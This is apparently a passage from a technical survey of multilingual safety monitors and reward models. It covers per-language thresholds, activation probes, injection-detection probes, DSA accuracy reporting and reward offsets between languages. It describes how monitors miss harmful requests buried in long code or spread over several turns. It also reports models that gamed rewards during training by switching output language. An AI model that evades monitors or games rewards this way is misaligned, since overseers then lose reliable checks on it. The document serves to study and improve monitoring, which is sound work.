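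These checks show that the better response usually remained better after translation, but not that the rejected response was equally bad in every language. If a translation softened a harmful answer, a higher score for it would be correct. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), which also used machine translation, cautions that neither automatic metrics nor its authors' own checks could guarantee that a prompt stayed equally harmful.

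Translation seems unlikely to explain everything, because clumsy wording should lower the score of an ordinary chat answer, and chat scores rose too. Gureja and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark with a weaker translator, NLLB, and found that evaluators picked the preferred response 1% to 3% more often on the Google version. Running the Cambridge evaluators on both versions would directly test how much the scores themselves depend on the translator.

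### A threshold for each language

The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. Zhou and colleagues did the equivalent by subtracting from each score the difference between the average for its language and the overall average. This reduced the reward models' average acceptance gap from 33.4 points to 11.6.

They also report that the correction removed 100% of the variation in average scores between languages, but subtracting the difference would do that in any dataset. The fall in the acceptance gap is real evidence that the correction helps. With only 100 responses per language in each category, chance alone would leave roughly 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages (again assuming bell-shaped scores), so the correction may have removed most of the systematic gap. It would probably work less well on new text, because the researchers apparently calculated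 and tested the corrections on the same responses.

The method works on the benchmark because the content is supposed to be the same in every language. In live traffic, if users of one language send more harmful requests, their average safety score should be lower, and raising it to match the others would let more harm through. An operator therefore needs translations of the same texts or, better, labelled local texts. The operator also has to measure the direction of the error for each classifier, because classifiers can err in opposite directions in the same language. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective would have led to moderation of about four times as many German tweets as their English translations, whereas the Cambridge reward models were more lenient in German than in English.

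If a monitor ranks conversations less accurately in one language than in another, setting a separate threshold for each language can equalise either the rate of missed cases or the rate of false alerts, but not both. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01 in English, but a recall of only 0.60 at the same false positive rate in another language. With bell-shaped scores, the AUROC would look only slightly lower in the other language, at about 0.966 compared with 0.995 in English. But lowering the threshold in that language until recall reached 0.90 would raise the false positive rate to nearly 10%, producing about 97,000 false alerts per million conversations instead of 9,990.

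Rankings get worse in some languages. In Zhou and colleagues' results, one reward model picks the better chat response 97% of the time in English but 56% in Hebrew, which is close to guessing, although they describe such accuracy as uniformly high. Per-language thresholds work even less well on mixed-language text, because the operator first has to decide which language a text is in.

### Activation probes on new data and new languages

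Researchers disagree about how much a new threshold can fix for activation probes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of 23 languages, supports the optimistic view. It finds the direction in a model's internal states that points from harmless prompts to harmful ones, then scores each prompt by how far it lies along that direction. According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, these scores separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages almost as well as in English, even though the models' refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Resetting the threshold with a few examples from the target language recovered much of the lost refusal.

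Balani and Panda argue that the harmless prompts in that study were too easy. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, first with harmless prompts from an unrelated source and then with prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them. Some of the AUROC scores were:

| Language | Unrelated prompts, Qwen2.5-7B | Look-alike prompts, Qwen2.5-7B | Look-alike prompts, Aya Expanse 8B |
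|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The results for the two models are very similar, and in Amharic no threshold would help much with the look-alike prompts. But the experiment may exaggerate the loss, because a small translation model produced all the test prompts, and look-alike prompts often depend on one word. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but a translation that asked how to kill a python would not match its label. Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them letter by letter with the originals, though such an error would barely show in that comparison. They also describe both groups of XSTest prompts as safe,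 presumably by mistake.

Both tests are relevant to a monitor. Most ordinary conversations look nothing like an attack, so the easy test is a fair guide to how many of them the monitor will flag. But false alerts are most likely on the look-alikes, and they would affect users who ask innocent questions in Amharic about a medicine or a computer process.

#### Changes of length, conversation and model

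Tests of probes under other kinds of shift suggest how suddenly they can fail. Because a linear probe averages over all the tokens in a prompt, a short attack inside a very long text has almost no effect on its score. In tests at Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests among long stretches of computer code. They had trained these probes on short prompts and conversations only. The error rates were:

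| Classifier | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks over several turns | False alarms, ordinary short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but that alone did not solve the problem. The rolling-window version calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. Training the ordinary attention probe on long texts also worked, but required 22 times the training resources. A probe that does respectably on short attacks can evidently miss nearly everything when the input changes in a way its developers did not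 test, and none of the main test sets varied the language.

Operators may also replace the monitored model. A probe's weights fit one model's internal states and are useless for another's. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) instead describe each text by its angular distance from a fixed set of several hundred reference texts. Every model can process the same reference texts, so a probe trained on these distances can be used on a new model without new labels.

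For unsafe responses, AUROC fell from 0.949 on the original model to 0.864 on another in the same group with prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and from 0.875 to 0.836 with prompts from ToxicChat. On three models from outside the group, it ranged from 0.575 to 0.876. When both the model and the dataset changed, it was 0.651 in one direction and 0.796 in the other. Bakker and Louizos report larger losses in recall at a false positive rate of 10%, which would produce about 99,900 false alerts in the million conversations above. Their main experiments don't test new languages. The safety labels came from Llama Guard 3, so even a probe that transferred perfectly would reproduce that model's mistakes.

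There is one encouraging result on language. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether an AI agent had just received a tool result, such as an email, with an attacker's instructions hidden in it. They built a Chinese copy of their English test environment. On attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all new to the probe, the AUROC scores for Qwen3-8B were:

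| Training data | Tested in English | Tested in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The losses from switching between English and Chinese are small, and training on both languages nearly removes them. But the result covers only one model, and English and Chinese are the two most common languages in many training sets. Detecting an instruction in the wrong place also differs from detecting harmful content, which depends more on slang and local norms.

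### What operators disclose

Outsiders can rarely measure a monitor's errors, so they depend on what its operator publishes. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report indicators of accuracy for their automated moderation in each official language of the member states. The first reports in a common format, covering the second half of 2025, were due in early 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms.

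Comparing accuracy is much harder. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited the reports of the eight largest social media platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn reported on 22, although the audit contradicts itself by also listing LinkedIn as reporting by country, and X reported on seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content. Country is a poor substitute for language because a figure for Belgium, for example, mixes Dutch, French and German, so it can't show that a classifier fails in one of them.

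The platforms' overall figures have a further problem. If accuracy, precision p and recall r come from the same set of texts, they determine the share of violating content, π, in that set:

1 − accuracy = π[(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p].

The last column below uses this formula, and the others are the platforms' own figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
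|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible (over 100%) |

TikTok evidently didn't measure accuracy on a random sample of posts, since 96% of posts can't be violations. It may have used posts that the system had already flagged. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same texts, perhaps because it averaged results from different systems or countries. YouTube's accuracy of 99% is almost uninformative, because its classifier caught about one violation in 700 and would have been about as accurate if it had flagged nothing.

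In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls the accuracy indicators published so far essentially meaningless and argues that counts of removals and appeals can't replace human judgments of a sample. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more innocent posts, but the precision can't be calculated from appeals, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

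These rules concern platforms' moderation of posts, not AI developers' monitoring of their own models. Users can't work out how many harmless conversations Qwen's guard will flag, even from the F1 scores Qwen published for each language. They could if the developer published recall and the false positive rate for each language, and explained where the test texts came from and how many there were.

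### Estimating errors from a small sample

An operator can produce such figures without a large annotation budget. To estimate recall in one language, native speakers label texts until they have, say, 100 harmful ones, and the operator counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags a share p of n harmful texts, a good 95% confidence interval for the true recall is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

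Unlike the simpler textbook formula, it still works when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1. Applied to the earlier example of 1,000 harmful conversations, it gives:

| Flagged, out of 100 harmful texts | 95% interval for recall | Missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 55 to 174 |
| 60 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 309 to 498 |

The intervals don't overlap, so 100 harmful texts per language are enough to reveal a gap of this size, but too few to distinguish a recall of 0.90 from one of 0.85.

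The false positive rate is easier to estimate, because the operator already knows how many alerts there were. Suppose the monitor raises 10,890 alerts in a million conversations. As part of the review the operator does anyway, reviewers label 300 of the alerts at random and find 25 harmful. Precision is then between 6% and 12%, so between about 9,600 and 10,300 of the alerts are false. Nearly all of the million conversations are harmless, so the false positive rate is between 0.96% and 1.03%.

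Recall remains harder to estimate, because conversations without an alert are so rarely harmful. Even if reviewers found no harm in 1,000 of them, there could still be nearly 3,000 missed cases in the million, because if 0.3% of them were harmful, a sample of that size would contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that there were fewer than 200, reviewers would have to label almost 15,000 of these conversations in each language without finding a harmful one.

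This is why the harmful texts for a recall test usually have to come from elsewhere, such as user reports or native speakers who write realistic examples. The monitor's own alerts are unsuitable because it has, by definition, caught all of them, so its recall would look perfect. The estimate then applies to the kinds of harm in the collection. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, but 100 rewordings of five requests provide little more information than the original five.

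Testing 20 languages takes about 2,000 harmful texts in total. About one of the 20 confidence intervals will miss the true recall by chance, so an operator who finds slightly lower recall in one language than in the rest should draw a second sample from that language before changing its threshold.

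## Using a classifier as a reward signal in many languages

A monitor scores what people and models write. A classifier used as a reward also influences what the model writes next, because training samples many responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the classifier overrates some kind of bad response, the model tends to produce that kind during training and learn to repeat it.

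Suppose that 1% of a model's responses have a flaw that the classifier mistakes for top quality. A monitor using this classifier would let that 1% through. If a developer instead samples 64 responses to each prompt and trains on the highest-scoring one, about 47% of prompts (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) will have a flawed response among the 64, and the developer will train on a flawed response for all of those prompts. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection over many rounds, and the flaw becomes more common in each.

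### Toxicity scores as rewards

Early work used toxicity scores directly as rewards. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 complete the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts and set the reward to 1 minus the Perspective score of the completion. In a second version, they called Perspective after every sentence and rewarded any fall in the score. These rewards add up to the same total, apart from a constant, but they also identify which sentence raised the score. The average score of the most toxic of four completions per prompt fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Perspective also graded the results, so the test could not have detected toxic text that Perspective misses.

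A biased classifier used as a reward signal passes its bias on to the model being trained. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, warned that a classifier which often mistakes names of minority groups for toxic language steers a model away from mentioning those groups. They trained a reward model designed to reduce this bias and reported lower toxicity than earlier methods on automatic metrics.

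In another language the error can go the other way. As mentioned earlier, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and its English equivalent at 0.97. The reward would then be 0.90 for the Hindi word and 0.03 for the English one, so training would hardly discourage the Hindi word.

### Why same-language pairs cannot fix a common scale

For a pair of responses to the same prompt x, call the preferred one y_w and the other y_l. The loss that developers usually apply to such pairs comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

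L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher. Now add any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt to both scores:

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the difference between them, so it doesn't change the loss. For example, a model that scores two English responses 2 and 1, and their Hindi translations 7 and 6, has a loss of 0.31 on both pairs. This holds even if the added amount depends on the language, as long as both responses in a pair are in the same language.

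A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly in every language and still score one language far above another, which is consistent with the offsets the Cambridge study measured. The preference labels contain no information about these offsets, so the offsets must come from something else, such as the underlying language model. To set a common scale, some training pairs would have to compare responses in different languages, and bilingual annotators would have to judge them.

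### When the offset matters in training

Whether the offset does any harm depends on which responses the training method compares. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and turns each reward R into an advantage:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every response in the group is in Hindi, an offset of 5 raises each reward and the mean by 5 and doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

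A reward model's offset for one language does not cancel when a group contains responses in several languages. If the model scores a Hindi response 0.5 higher than an equally good English one, the mean of the two is 0.25 above the English score and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1 for Hindi and −1 for English. An offset of 0.05 would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the offset when the scores differ in no other way. If only one of eight equally good responses is in Hindi and the rest are in English, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare switch to the favored language is reinforced even more strongly.

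Responses in real groups also differ in quality, which reduces the effect. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and half the responses are in each language, an offset of 0.5 produces an average gap of about 0.49 between the languages' advantages, compared with 2 when all responses are equally good. This still pushes training steadily toward one language, while quality differences unrelated to language average out.

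Many developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Without group normalisation, the best trade-off between reward and this penalty multiplies the odds of a response in the favoured language by e^(c/β), where c is the offset and β is the penalty's weight. With an offset of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the odds rise 148-fold, so a language that began with 1% of responses would end up with 60%.

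These figures come from the formulas, not from measurements. They hold only if the model sometimes answers in a second language, because training can't reinforce a response that never occurs.

### Experiments in which models changed language

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models could learn to earn higher rewards by switching languages, but they did not train any to find out. The nearest experiment is on translation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Chinese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score that works in several languages. They also had GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in the training, compare the results with the untrained model's translations:

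| Training method | Output not in Chinese | Win rate against untrained model | Output not in Chinese, with language penalty | Win rate, with language penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

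Without the penalty, the model trained with ordinary GRPO stopped translating into Chinese in most cases. The second version of GRPO did no better, which is expected because an offset remains as long as the group mean mixes languages. The model behaved similarly with Japanese. One response to the request for a Japanese translation was plain English and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A real Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69, so the English text had the higher total.

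This confirms that training can exploit a score that favours the wrong language. But readability isn't a value judgement, and the Japanese readability formula wasn't designed for English text. None of these studies shows a model switching languages to score higher with a harmlessness reward model.

In a related finding, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on a signal from their own verification inserted non-English tokens into English stories. The paper gives an example but does not report how often this happened.

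It is also hard to predict which language a reward would favour. The Cambridge reward models gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web, but *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found two reward models with a notable bias towards English. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), LLM judges compared an English answer with one in the language of the question. Some, including Aya Expanse 32B, almost always chose English, while others almost always chose the other language. Aya Expanse was also one of the Cambridge judges, which as a group gave Hindi higher scores than English. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on whether a judge scores answers one at a time or side by side.

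Models also change language when the reward contains no errors. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a small Llama model trained on Ukrainian maths problems received a reward only for correct answers. Its reasoning switched abruptly from Ukrainian to English, and accuracy jumped at the same time. The reward favoured English because the model solves more problems in that language, but a user who wants to check the reasoning in Ukrainian can no longer do so.

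### How well reward models rank within a language

When all the responses in a comparison share a language, what matters is how well the reward model ranks them. M-RewardBench, the multilingual benchmark from the previous section, measures how often an evaluator picks the better of two responses. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, published newer scores (the row for the other 17 languages follows from their averages):

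| Accuracy, % | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90.8 | 90.2 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 |
| French | 91.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 80.8 |
| Italian | 91.3 | 91.0 | 84.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| Dutch | 91.5 | 91.3 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| Spanish | 91.5 | 90.9 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| Portuguese | 91.3 | 90.6 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 79.6 |
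| Other 17 languages | 90.6 | 87.3 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
| All 23 | 90.8 | 88.2 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 78.9 |

The Skywork reward model was trained only on English preferences, but it is built on a multilingual language model and still ranks well in these European languages. It loses more than 3 points on average in the other languages, and that average could hide one or two weak ones. Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy tends to be lower in languages with fewer resources.

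A model trained on many languages does slightly better. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, scores 89.2% on M-RewardBench and 90.8% on the English original, a gap of less than 2 points. On IndoPref, a test of Indonesian preferences, it scores 74.1%, the best result of all the models compared. The Indonesian test is therefore probably harder or its labels noisier, and the 15-point difference does not measure how much worse the judge performs because of the language itself. Even so, a judge that scores near 90% on translated English prompts can score much lower on a different set of preferences.

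A judge's benchmark accuracy is also a poor predictor of how useful it will be as a reward. Anugraha and colleagues trained the same Qwen model separately with two judges, then measured how often its answers beat those of GPT-4.1-mini in 23 languages. The original model won 39.1% of the time. Training with mR3 raised this to 45.2%, and training with NVIDIA's Nemotron-Multilingual to 47.0%. Yet the two judges are level on M-RewardBench, and mR3 is 10 points ahead on MM-Eval, another multilingual benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini chose the winners in comparisons that included its own answers, so the absolute win rates mean little, but this problem applies equally to the results for both judges.

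### Reusing an English reward

Preference labels are scarce in most languages, so a reward model trained on English preferences would be useful if it also worked in other languages. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that such models scored higher on average than ones trained on preferences in the target language.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, needed no separate reward model. They took a Llama model that had already been tuned on English preferences and compared it with its own earlier version:

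r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability before tuning. A response that became more probable presumably has the qualities that people preferred. The researchers scored a Spanish response, for example, as an answer to the English instruction, with an added request to reply in Spanish. They then checked how often the reward agreed with GPT-4o about which of two responses was better, using 100 pairs per language:

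| What the reward model scores | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instruction, original response | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Instruction and response in the target language | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| English instruction, response translated into English | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Separate reward model trained on real chats | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

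Scoring translated responses was no better than chance, although translating the input worked well for toxicity classifiers. The tasks differ because an insult often survives a mediocre translation, while two decent answers may differ mainly in wording, which the translator replaces. Llama also translated the responses itself, and a better translator might give much better results.

The English-instruction method clearly beats scoring everything in the target language, but its lead over the separate reward model is within the margin of error. Accuracy outside English is also modest, at about 0.65. Still, two rounds of training on these labels raised the model's win rate by an average of 12.7 points. The gain was 6.0 points after controlling for length, so longer answers probably account for about half of the 12.7 points, even though the reward included a length penalty.

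### Rewards with checkable answers

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of multilingual reinforcement learning, trained nine base models in 11 languages and tested them in up to 18. The tasks were puzzles in areas such as arithmetic and logic, and a program checked each answer. Correct answers earned extra reward for the right format and for reasoning in a chosen language. The study used no value judgements or reward model, so it can't show how a value classifier's errors would spread.

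It does show what can go wrong with a nearly perfect reward. On the puzzles used in training, improvements spread widely between languages. Training in English raised Swahili scores by 17 points, compared with 32 for training in Swahili. But training also damaged abilities that weren't rewarded. Qwen3-4B, for instance, improved slightly on easy maths problems but lost about 16 points on hard ones in the language it was trained in and about 21 in other languages. Training only on English prompts mostly prevented the losses on hard maths. Training on all 11 languages, including English, was less effective and left some models with large losses. Some Qwen models trained only in Swahili or Telugu got much worse at unfamiliar puzzles with English content, while their scores in the training language held steady.

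Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not tune the settings for each language, so some of the losses may be avoidable. A developer who uses a value classifier would face the same side effects as well as the classifier's own mistakes, and testing only in the training language could miss both.

### Remedies

#### Comparing like with like

The simplest protection is to compare each response only with others in its own language. In GRPO, this means calculating the mean and standard deviation separately for each language within a group. The two equally good responses in Hindi and English would then each be alone in their subgroup, with an advantage of zero. This removes the offset, but it also removes any pressure to answer in the language of the question, so answering in that language needs a separate reward.

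*MO-GRPO* instead normalises each type of reward separately before adding them up, so that a score with a wide spread cannot dominate the others. If the two responses to the Japanese request had been in one group, ordinary GRPO would have given the English text +1 and the translation −1. With separate normalisation, the English text gets +1 for readability and −1 for accuracy, the translation gets the reverse, and both total zero. This works because the accuracy score is lower for text in the wrong language. With a single reward model, the method is identical to GRPO and the offset remains.

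Zhang and colleagues tested same-language comparisons in a simpler form of training. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and used the Skywork model to pick the best response and another that scored about two standard deviations below average. They then trained on the pair with a loss that depends only on which response is preferred. On language and knowledge tests, a nine-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings. The paper reports gains in 11 of 14 for a smaller model, but its table shows seven gains, each under one point.

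They also tried pairs that mix languages, and checked that each language supplied the preferred and the rejected response about equally often. Average rewards differed between languages by at most 0.9, compared with a spread of about 6 within each language, so the offset was small to begin with. However, all seven languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, while the biggest offsets in the Cambridge study were in languages like Hindi and Hebrew.

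Labelling responses once, before training, may work better than scoring them live. On Danish tasks, training on fixed labels raised scores by about 0.6 points, while live scoring left them within 0.2 points of the starting level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop in which the model exploits the reward model's biases. They did not measure those biases directly, and they call the comparison suggestive.

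#### Rewarding the right language

Adding a language penalty nearly eliminated non-Chinese output in the translation experiment. The same language detector was used to apply the penalty and measure the result, so that measurement alone could be misleading, but the win rate under the independent judge also rose from 33% to 72%.

The language penalty or bonus has to be larger than the reward model's offset between languages. If the reward model favours Hindi by 0.5 and an English answer to an English question earns a bonus of 0.1, Hindi is still ahead by 0.4. In the two-response example, normalisation then gives the Hindi answer +1 and the English answer −1, the same as without the bonus.

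A language reward is itself a classifier that training can game. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, show an output in which the lines start in Thai and continue in scraps of English and mathematical notation. They check the language line by line instead of once per response. The model earns the bonus only for correct answers, and the required share of lines rises from 10% to 95% during training. Averaged over maths questions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, the results for a four-billion-parameter model were:

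| Reward | Correct | Lines in the question's language | Correct and at least 90% in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 75.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Plus a bonus for the whole response | 69.0% | 91.9% | 48.6% |
| Plus a line-by-line bonus with a rising target | 73.9% | 96.9% | 71.0% |

The line-by-line version recovers most of the accuracy lost to the cruder bonus. In Dobler and colleagues' larger study, rewarding reasoning in the language of the question lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 4.1 points on average compared with rewarding English, with bigger losses in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The model must also use the language occasionally before training starts. Dobler and colleagues tried this reward only where at least 2.5% of the initial reasoning was in the right language.

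#### Multilingual preference data

More preference labels in more languages should improve ranking within each language. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compared two reward models trained on human-labelled data. The multilingual model scored 82.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark, and the English model scored 79.9%. Response length also affected the English model's scores much more, a weakness that a model trained on those scores would readily exploit.

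By the Bradley–Terry argument, though, even a million such pairs do not determine the offset between languages if each pair stays within one language. Adding a modest number of cross-language pairs, with ties allowed, might do more to put the languages on a common scale than adding many more within-language pairs. Researchers could also use the cross-language pairs to test whether a reward model scores one language higher when the content is equally good.

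#### Held-out judges and native raters

If the reward keeps rising but an independent judge finds no improvement, the model is probably gaming the reward. In the translation experiment, the total reward rose, but the judge's 33% win rate revealed the problem. Developers would need to run this check in each language, because gains in English could hide a decline in Thai.

The judge must differ enough from the reward model to make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' reward model is built on Qwen3, and their main judge is a newer Qwen. That judge preferred the smaller trained model to its original in all seven languages, with win rates from 55% to 66%. When the French-made Magistral was the judge, the trained model's win rate was slightly below 50% in Danish and English. Magistral may be wrong, since it is less accurate on M-RewardBench, but the two related Qwen models could also both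 favor responses that people would not. The study has no human ratings to show which explanation is right.

Native speakers can check whether a model has learned to game the judge it was trained with. Anugraha and colleagues had 20 native speakers rate samples in 12 languages, and they found mR3's reasoning clearly better than that of the Qwen model it was built on. However, they rated the judge's explanations, not the answers of the model trained with it. To check for gaming, raters should compare that model's answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. With 200 pairs in a language, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to confirm that a 60% win rate is above 50%. Confirming a win rate of 53.8%, the larger model's result in Danish under the Qwen judge, would take about 670 pairs.
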